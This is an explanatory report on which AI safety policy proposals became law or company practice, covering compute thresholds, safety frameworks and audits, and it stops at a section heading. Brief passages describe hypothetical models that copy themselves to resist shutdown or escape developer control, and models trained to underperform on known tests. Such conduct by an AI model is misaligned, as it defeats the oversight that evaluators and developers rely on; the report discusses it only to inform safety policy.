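# Which AI safety policy proposals were adopted, and what predicted it

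## Where the proposals came from and what counts as adoption

AI safety policy covers the laws, standards and company rules that aim to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Between 2018 and 2023, before the laws were passed, a fairly small circle of researchers, charities and company employees published proposals for most of the measures that legislators now argue over: tests for dangerous abilities, outside audits, accident reports, licences, liability for harm, legal duties that begin at a set amount of computing power, and pauses in development. By December 2026, some of these were law in California or the European Union, some survived only as company practice, and some had not been adopted at all.

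People disagree about why some AI safety policy proposals were adopted and others were not. Some argue that a proposal passes when the leading developers are willing to accept it. Others credit the experts and advocates who brought it into government, and still others credit alarming events and public worry. Judging between these explanations requires first establishing who proposed what and what counts as adoption.

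The proposals mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify these models by training compute, the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train them. A safety-community proposal is a policy that researchers or organisations concerned with catastrophic AI risk published before any government or company adopted it.

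### The people and organisations

Much of the research came from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), funded a good deal of work in the field. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, published twelve policy ideas of his own in April 2023. The Future of Life Institute does more campaigning. Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, told the US Senate that it had worked on policy since 2014 and had coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of voluntary norms, in 2017.

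The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is best known for a one-sentence statement it published on 30 May 2023. The statement, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but proposed no policy. The same day, the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) that there had been "no hint of a pause". ARC Evals, a testing team, examined GPT-4 for dangerous behaviour before OpenAI released it. In December 2023 the team left its parent, the Alignment Research Center, and became METR, a separate nonprofit.

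Many of the other authors worked for companies that the proposals would govern, especially OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The groups overlapped. Miles Brundage was at the Future of Humanity Institute when he led a 2018 paper on AI misuse and at OpenAI when he led its 2020 successor. Jade Leung made the same move between 2020 and 2023, and Allan Dafoe went from Oxford to Google DeepMind. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, co-wrote all four of the large multi-author papers described below and also answered GovAI's survey.

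### What they asked for

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) forecast how criminals and hostile states might use AI and discussed how to prevent it. Its 26 authors included staff of OpenAI and Open Philanthropy. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) began with the complaint that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders had no way to check whether anyone kept them. Its ten recommendations, written by 59 authors and building on a workshop of April 2019, were closer to something a legislature could enact. They included that a task force research how to conduct and fund third-party audits, that developers share more information about incidents, and that at least one developer measure in detail the computing power used by a single project. None of the recommendations called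 for binding law, though the report described private audits as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it.

The tone changed in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also called for new regulators to oversee the large data centers used for training, and for liability rules for harm that AI causes (Fortune, 2023). Three weeks later, the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) turned these requests into seven recommendations, several of them severe. Accredited outside auditors would have to certify a high-risk system before anyone could deploy it. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment before getting access to large amounts of specialized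 computing power. Developers of general-purpose systems would be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for resulting harm even if nobody could show carelessness.

Research papers followed within weeks. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, made the case for two kinds of test: whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks, and whether it is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. In July Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, offered the fullest design for a legal regime. It had three parts:

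- processes for setting safety standards, including risk assessment before release and scrutiny by outside experts;
- registration and reporting duties, so that regulators could see what developers were doing;
- means of enforcement, from a supervisory authority with power to fine up to a government licence for deploying a frontier model and perhaps for developing one.

The most detailed paper in favour of licensing did not call for it immediately. It described licensing as suitable only for the highest-risk activities, and warned that requiring licences for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. Licensing is therefore only a qualified example of a defeated safety-community proposal.

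The last of the main texts, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), dates from 26 September. An RSP is a developer's written statement of which capabilities it can handle safely with its present protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go on. A good one, on METR's account, has five components:

- limits: which test results would show that further scaling is unsafe;
- protections: what the developer now does to contain the risk;
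- evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs;
- response: a readiness to pause if capabilities pass the limits and protections cannot catch up quickly;
- accountability: how outsiders can verify all this, and how the policy may change.

METR presented RSPs as a first step that companies could take on their own. It did not expect voluntary commitments to be enough, and a month later it reworded the passage on this because readers worried that RSPs looked like a substitute for regulation.

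These texts propose the same measures at quite different strengths. In 2020 the proposal on outside audits was for a task force to consider them, but by April 2023 it was to bar a system from sale without an audit certificate. Incident reporting began as voluntary sharing among developers, with anonymity to protect their reputations. The Future of Life Institute then wanted national agencies to mandate records of incidents, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators could require reports of accidents above a certain severity. The claim that the safety community proposed audits is therefore too loose to check against a statute.

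### The GovAI survey

GovAI also tried to measure how far experts agreed. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, seven researchers invited 92 people at AI companies, universities and civil society groups to take a survey, and 51 responded. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). "AGI labs" meant companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks), plus Microsoft and Meta.

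*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reported near-unanimous agreement as its main finding. All but one respondent (98%) agreed that labs should follow each of seven practices: assessing risks before deployment, testing for dangerous capabilities, commissioning third-party model audits, restricting unsafe uses, hiring outside teams to attack their models, monitoring deployed systems, and reviewing research for harm before publication. The average rating across all 50 statements was 1.39.

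*New Survey*, a June 2023 summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists all 50 statements in order of support. Registering large training runs with a government came 43rd and notifying a government before deployment came 46th, although reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other labs came tenth. On notification before deployment, lab employees averaged 0.5 and academics 1.5. The groups were small (25 respondents from labs, 13 from academia) and the difference was not statistically significant, but lab employees may have liked oversight less when it involved a government.

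Schuett and his co-authors conceded that their choice of experts probably favoured people they already knew, and that abstract wording probably raised agreement. Later reviewers pressed both points in two reviews released in May 2025 by The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research. Both reviewers rated the paper highly, according to Pacchiardi and Reinstein's *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (2025). But the first reviewer suspected that safety-minded people were over-represented, according to The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025). The excerpts in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* include a question about whether respondents would still back third-party audits if these significantly delayed product releases. They also include a complaint that the survey was partly circular,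 because GovAI drew some of the statements from what labs already did or planned to do, and then found that lab employees agreed with them.

The list of respondents supports the worry about the sample. Of the thirty-three people who let GovAI print their names, eleven worked at Google DeepMind and eleven, including some of the same people, had co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks* or *Frontier AI Regulation*. So the survey is good evidence that a particular network had converged on a list of practices by May 2023, but poor evidence that experts at large had. It also cannot separate what experts favoured from what developers would accept, because half of these experts worked for developers. The survey did not ask about licensing or liability. Every statement concerned what companies should do, and respondents could endorse a practice without wanting a law that required it.

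### The laws, orders and commitments

Nine instruments carry most of the later history:

- 30 October 2023: Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, introduced the first compute threshold in force anywhere, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*; President Trump revoked it on taking office.
- 21 May 2024: in the Seoul commitments, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, their written policies on which risks they test for and how they respond.
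- 13 June 2024: the EU AI Act set duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones above a compute threshold.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California SB 1047, which the state legislature had passed.
- 10 July 2025: the EU Code of Practice gave developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models.
- 29 September 2025: California SB 53 became law, with duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents.
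- December 2025: New York's RAISE Act became law, with similar duties that apply from January 2027.
- June 2026: a US executive order called for voluntary government access to top models before release.
- July 2026: Illinois SB 315 became law, with annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

### Four verdicts

A proposal counts as adopted when a law or order makes it binding in substantially the form proposed. It counts as weakened when the binding rule leaves out a main element, and as practised when developers follow it without a legal duty to do so. Any other proposal counts as not adopted.

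METR's proposal, read as a demand that every frontier developer have an RSP with all five components, shows how the verdicts work. While the idea existed only on paper, the verdict was "not adopted". By late September 2023 METR could already point to a blog post from Anthropic, a press release from a California state senator and a speech by the British technology secretary, all on responsible scaling. Anthropic had published its own policy and no law required one, so the verdict became "practised". The Seoul commitments spread the practice to more companies without changing the verdict. SB 53 changed it to "weakened". Large developers in California must now publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose their own limits, and the law doesn't require them to pause when protections fall behind. It therefore lacks the response component, which gave an RSP its force. If a statute also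 required the pause, the verdict would be "adopted".

Someone who had asked only that developers publish a framework could call the same statute adopted. Each verdict therefore needs a named text to compare against, a place and a date. Executive Order 14110 required reporting on large training runs from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025, so that proposal was adopted in the United States for about fifteen months. Signing the EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duties it spells out are law under the AI Act. A measure found only in the Code is closer to "practised", while one that rests on the Act can count as "adopted" or "weakened".

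Bills can also lose elements and then fail altogether. An early version of SB 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the bill's compute threshold. Political pressure had removed that clause by the summer of 2024, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article. When Newsom then vetoed the bill, one reason he gave was that it would not cover smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. Although the legislature had weakened SB 1047, its verdict is "not adopted" because nothing became binding.

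### Why origin is hard to prove

None of the four verdicts depends on whether the proposal influenced the government. A government may enact what GovAI recommended even if no one in it has read GovAI's work. Three difficulties make it hard to claim that a proposal influenced policy.

Many of the measures were in use elsewhere long before they were proposed for AI. Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity already had audits, approvals or incident reports. Brundage and colleagues in 2020 modelled audits on finance and air travel, and incident sharing on cybersecurity. Anderljung and colleagues cited air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking as precedents for licensing. A legislator who wants AI companies to report accidents can copy the requirement from an aviation regulator. In one case, advocates plainly borrowed from government. The Future of Life Institute wrote that its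 scheme for mandatory audits "could be derived from" the conformity assessments in the EU's draft AI Act. An audit rule in Europe is therefore weak evidence that the institute had any effect there.

Companies also helped write the proposals. OpenAI employed the lead author of the 2020 paper. *Frontier AI Regulation* had four authors affiliated with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind and one with Microsoft, although a note on its first page says that authorship did not imply an employer's endorsement. The paper also lists regulatory capture, in which rules come to favour the industry they govern, among the dangers of its own approach. Even the Future of Life Institute, while campaigning for a pause, referred readers to a plan by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and several Anthropic employees for government monitoring of compute. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*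 notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. A law that follows one of these proposals may therefore reflect the influence of researchers, companies or both.

GovAI's survey team described a path in which companies experiment with a practice, a best practice emerges, standards bodies take it up, and legislators write the standard into law. METR hoped for something similar from RSPs. If AI law develops this way, a statute that matches a 2023 paper will usually match company practice as well, so it will be very hard to tell which of the two it came from.

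Matching text does not prove that a policy came from a particular proposal either. Anderljung and colleagues mentioned 10^26 FLOP as one possible line for regulation, estimated that the computing for such a training run would cost roughly $100 million or more, and declined to make a definite recommendation. Less than four months later, Executive Order 14110 used the same number. Its drafters may have taken the figure from the paper or from conversations with its authors. They may also have reasoned the same way and chosen the next round power of ten above the compute used to train the largest models of the day. Better evidence would be a drafter's own account, a dated series of drafts, or a feature so unusual that it has few other possible sources. Audits and incident reports are not unusual enough, because many other industries had them first. A legal duty triggered by the number of operations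 used in training has no close counterpart in aviation, medicine or banking, so its path into law is easier to trace.

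## Compute thresholds

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers. Other provisions of the law set out what the developers of those models must do. Researchers wanted thresholds because they worried about abilities that might appear in future models. If a law covered only "dangerous" models, developers could not know whether it applied to a model until they had paid to train the model and tested it.

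### Why researchers chose training compute

Lennart Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (April 2024) sets out the reasoning for compute thresholds most directly. Heim, then at GovAI, wrote it several months after the first threshold took effect, so the article defends an existing idea.

Training compute has the advantage that companies estimate it before they start a run, which can use tens of thousands of chips for a state-of-the-art model. A regulator can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the model against theft. Outsiders can check the figure too. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, as the Institute for Law & AI pointed out, and they can tell that a customer has run a very large job without seeing the model or its data.

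Compute also roughly tracks a model's ability. More compute lowers prediction error fairly smoothly, but particular skills can appear suddenly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could hardly add or multiply until training passed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Heim considered the measure's imprecision an advantage because a capability test measures one ability at a time, whereas a very large training run is grounds for caution about abilities that nobody thought to test.

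Cost rises with compute, so a high enough threshold exempts universities, start-ups and individual researchers without the law having to name them.

For most language models a short formula gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens floating-point operations (FLOP), where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26 FLOP. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens.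 Some newer designs send each token through only part of the network. The formula then counts only the parameters in that part, so training a trillion-parameter model can take far less than 10^26 FLOP.

In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the cost of reaching the two most common thresholds. He assumed in 2024 that a developer rented Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and got 40% of their rated speed, or 8 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes 34.7 million chip-hours and costs $69 million. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs raised the estimate to about $104 million, compared with $10.4 million for 10^25 FLOP.

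The prices are out of date, but they show how different the two thresholds looked at the time. Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many companies had spent more than $10 million, probably including France's Mistral. Clark predicted that the EU, which had chosen the lower threshold, would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected.

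### From papers to law

Between 2020 and 2023, the early proposals moved from measuring compute to using it as a trigger for duties. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Some other proposals, collected by the Institute for Law & AI, set the threshold above every model already deployed, at 10^26 or even 10^27 FLOP, so that it would cover only future systems.

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set compute thresholds above which developers had to report to the government. The thresholds were 10^26 operations for any model and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to disclose current and planned training, share the results of tests in which people attack the model to find its weaknesses, and describe their safety measures. The order did not require government approval to train or release a model. It also called for reports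 on very large computing clusters, and for cloud companies to identify certain foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed rules for cloud companies in January 2024 and for developers that September. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and told agencies to review what they had done under it, which left it uncertain whether either set of rules would be adopted.

No publicly known model had passed 10^26 when Heim wrote, although one biological model appeared to be above the lower threshold. xAI's Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, is the first model clearly above 10^26 on Epoch AI's estimates. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after the revocation. A training run of that size takes months, and the order covered training in progress, so the reporting requirement very probably applied to Grok 3 before its release.

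Four later laws use a threshold of the same kind. CSIS, the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* and the law firm Cooley (2026) describe their scope:

| Law | Line | Other test | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None, and the Commission can add smaller models | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
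| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | All developers: transparency reports, incident reports. Large developers: a published safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | Annual revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | Further risk criteria | A risk management plan, user protection, reports to the government |

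Heim attributes the gap between 10^25 and 10^26 to different aims rather than a technical disagreement. A government that chose 10^25 had decided that models like GPT-4 already needed oversight. The American order assumed that no existing model was worrying enough and aimed at the next generation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, write in their critique *Beyond FLOPs* that neither government spelled this out.

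The European threshold is also much more flexible. Crossing it creates only a presumption of "systemic risk", which a developer can try to rebut. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It is less clear whether the Commission will use its flexibility. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged it to update the figure, which was chosen in 2023, but it had not committed to doing so.

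Under California's SB 53, the Department of Technology can recommend changes to the law's definitions, but the legislature must pass them. The department's first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. An earlier draft would have let the state's attorney general revise the definitions.

The state laws use a revenue test to exclude smaller companies, which researchers had expected a compute threshold to do alone. As chips get cheaper, smaller companies will eventually cross any fixed compute threshold. New York's bill first addressed this by considering the cost of the computing, as SB 1047 had. It also covered some cheaper models produced by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Legislators dropped both provisions and adopted California's revenue test, CSIS found. A pending bill in Michigan still relies on spending alone, with thresholds of more than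 $5 million on the model and $100 million on development over the previous year.

South Korea's law took effect in January 2026. A draft notice under the law combined the 10^26 threshold with other criteria, according to the law firm Baker Botts. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the test. Since outside estimates already put Grok 3's training compute at more than four times 10^26, either the other criteria excluded it or officials did not accept the estimates.

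Compute thresholds also appear in rules with different purposes. The US Treasury uses several, from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, to decide which American investments in Chinese AI it prohibits and which investors must report. The AI Diffusion Framework, a federal plan to keep the United States and its allies ahead in AI, proposed requirements for models above 10^26 FLOP, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The Trump administration abandoned that plan in May 2025.

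### How many models each line covers

Nobody outside the companies can count exactly how many models exceed a compute threshold, because developers now rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimates it from the number of chips and the length of the training run where it can, and otherwise from benchmark scores, which give estimates that are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. By about mid-2025, it had found 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not confidently rule out.

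The latest count, from CSIS, uses Epoch AI's figures as of May 2026. It lists three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Epoch AI had listed more models above the European threshold of 10^25 a year earlier, so the two counts must use different inclusion rules. The earlier list also put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold of 10^26, so its place among the three is doubtful. If the CSIS count is right, SB 53 covered only two developers that spring, xAI and OpenAI.

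The true number may be higher. SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, and outsiders know little about unreleased models.

In a rare disclosure on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He clarified that this included the training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold. One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California's SB 53, but the law requires transparency reports only for models that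 cross the threshold, which by McCandlish's account excludes most of that year's Claude models.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* extrapolated from past growth and estimated that by the end of 2028 about 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP (90% interval: 103 to 306) and about 81 would exceed 10^26 (45 to 148). The second estimate is probably too high if developers can reach the frontier without crossing 10^26. Clark's prediction about the EU has been more accurate, at least for the number of models.

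### Is compute too poor a proxy?

Critics had expected something like the Anthropic disclosure. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) called 10^26 arbitrary and argued that more efficient training would separate compute from risk. There are several ways for this to happen:

- Distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability for a fraction of the compute.
- Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, on Heim's figures.
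- A model can spend more computing power at run time, reasoning at length before it answers, and a threshold on training does not count this.
- Some dangerous models were never large. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

General progress in algorithms matters at least as much. Research cited by the Institute for Law & AI found that better algorithms had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, the just over 37 months between Executive Order 14110 and December 2026 would bring a gain of about 17 times, so a developer could now match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 using about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the European threshold. The calculation is crude and assumes that the old pace has held, though AI systems now do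 a growing share of the research.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worried that a developer might stop training just short of the threshold to avoid regulation, and release a model with more errors and biases as a result. This objection seems weak for frontier companies, which would lose far more from selling an inferior model than from publishing a safety framework. It is more plausible for a smaller company near the threshold, particularly in the EU.

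Heim replied to the general objection that a threshold is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Tests of those models' capabilities then determine how strict the rules should be. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise considered compute most useful as an initial metric. Heim compared compute thresholds to rules that classify cars by weight or buildings by height, which nobody expects to measure danger precisely. The threshold also need not fall as fast as algorithms improve, because society may learn to live safely with a given level of capability.

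The alternatives also have problems. Developers can test a model's capabilities only after they have paid to train it, different testers get different results, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. There is no agreed way to calculate "effective compute", which would adjust the total for better algorithms. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) supported the search for a shared measure but pointed out that loss leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore miss some of the gains that critics say compute misses.

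The filter argument answers the objection well when a large but harmless model crosses the threshold, because a closer review can clear it at modest cost. It is much weaker when a capable model stays below the threshold, because no review follows. The EU can still designate such a model, but California and New York have no equivalent power, so the model stays outside their laws until their legislatures act.

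McCandlish cited an incident connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that had fallen outside regulation because of the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic had called that threshold an acceptable starting point when it endorsed SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish accepted that this change would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. He also argued that rules should consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. A 10^25 threshold would cover more of today's frontier models, but it will also need revising if algorithms keep improving at close to their past rate.

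### Lighter duties

The EU, California and South Korea have adopted compute thresholds as triggers for legal duties, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The threshold in US federal safety policy lapsed with Executive Order 14110.

The duties attached to compute thresholds are weaker everywhere than those Anderljung and colleagues described. The EU comes closest, since a developer above its threshold must evaluate the model and reduce the risks it finds, but the Act doesn't require a licence or an outside evaluator. California mainly requires large developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report incidents. South Korea promised no investigations for at least a year. After that, a company that ignores an order to comply can be fined at most 30 million won, about $20,300.

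Stronger compute-threshold rules were proposed but not adopted. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King proposed a framework that would have required a license before deploying models above a compute threshold. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required a permit to train or release the largest models.

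## Safety frameworks, model evaluations and outside audits

Laws aimed at the largest developers, usually identified by training compute, start by requiring a safety framework. CSIS compared nine sets of rules for frontier models, including six state bills, the EU Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments, and all nine called for a published framework. METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in a blog post in September 2023, and California wrote a version of it into law two years and three days later. Proposals for government testers or private auditors to check developers' work have made much less progress.

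### From a blog post to the Seoul commitments

A responsible scaling policy consists of conditional promises, which METR illustrated with two examples. If a model could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon, its developer would need security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and could let people use the model only with restrictions that reliably blocked such help. If a model could copy itself, acquire resources and adapt to new obstacles, it might spread to millions of copies and become impractical to shut down, so its developer would also need very good security. For more extreme abilities, such as automating AI research, METR suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

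METR meant the scheme to suit people who disagreed about the danger. Those who feared a catastrophe would get a promise to stop development if tests found something alarming, while those who thought the fear premature would see development continue until then. Both groups had to trust the tests, but METR admitted that nobody yet knew how to catch early warning signs reliably without constant false alarms.

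METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months of its post. Anthropic had published its policy a week earlier. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) credited its own policy with encouraging the other two. METR may also deserve some credit, since it was already advising several parties on such policies in September 2023.

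In May 2024 the Seoul commitments extended the idea beyond these three companies. Each signatory promised to publish a framework and to withhold models whose risks it judged unacceptable. CSIS thinks the light wording probably reflects negotiations with the companies in the weeks before the summit. It reports that the number of signatories has since grown from 16 to 20. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, reports that 12 companies, including Anthropic, had frameworks by early 2026. Even if all 12 had signed the commitments, eight signatories would have had no framework of this kind a year after the February 2025 deadline.

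### How a framework works

A safety framework links a capability threshold to a way of testing whether a model has reached it and to the safeguards the developer must then have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.

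Above that threshold, Anthropic promises safeguards it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. Separate programs called classifiers screen what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Only trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, watches for new methods of attack, and maintains security controls against theft of the model.

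Testing is the weakest of the three parts. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests does not show that an amateur could build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It had already activated the safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without establishing that any model had definitely crossed the threshold. The conditional promise worked in this case only because Anthropic was willing to act without certainty and could afford the safeguards.

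The threshold for automated research is more mathematical. A model can cross it in either of two ways. It could be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or AI progress could run at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI was doing the research. Anthropic illustrates "double" with a year in which training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold:

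normal year: 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute

double the pace: 9 × 9 = 81 times, because two normal years fit into one

Past this threshold, the company promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert, but it doesn't promise to stop development.

Evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed even a numerical threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

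OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the same basic design under different names. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind defines "Critical Capability Levels". According to *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), all three companies specify who decides and which documents they need. Mengesha objects that each framework deals with one type of hazard at a time, inside one company. For example, none has a plan for a model that escapes its developer's control but fails to improve itself, or for an attack on computer networks that disables a biology laboratory's safety systems. The paper proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file their planned responses to such scenarios.

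### What companies loosened and tightened

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy was the closest to METR's proposal. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed this language. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR frame the original idea in 2023, led the rewrite.

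Anthropic gave several reasons. It said the tests were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, and that the federal government had turned against regulation. It also said one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards planned for later models alone. For instance, the think tank RAND had judged its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" to meet. Anthropic also argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would determine the pace of AI development.

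Williams and Freund listed what else Anthropic had loosened:

- Security strong enough to keep hostile states from stealing a model became a recommendation to the whole industry, where it had been a company promise.
- Anthropic no longer promised a written case that it had reduced the risks of automated AI research to an acceptable level.
- Radiological and nuclear weapons disappeared from the list of risks without explanation.

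Anthropic also added a risk report, published every three to six months, which covers some models that only its own staff can use, and a public list of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. It promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards where the cost is comparable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses part of the company's board, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

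How much Anthropic gave up depends on how firm the old pledge was. METR's original proposal let a developer continue if rivals' work was dangerous enough, provided it told its staff, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second version widened it. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also thought the old version gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

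The text included the exception, but Anthropic had let people believe the pledge was firm, so the critics have a fair complaint. The default also changed. Under METR's design, a developer that wanted to continue had to announce an exception. Anthropic now continues unless it decides otherwise, although its risk reports must acknowledge models it considers seriously dangerous. Anthropic's current policy still includes one conditional pause. If the company has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. The condition about competitors may never be met while several companies are near the frontier.

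According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some companies made their promises depend on what competitors do. At the same time, Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use, and Meta explained in more detail how it identifies risks.

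Frequent revision makes compliance hard to judge, because an outsider must first find out which version of a policy applied at the time. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

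### From company policy to law

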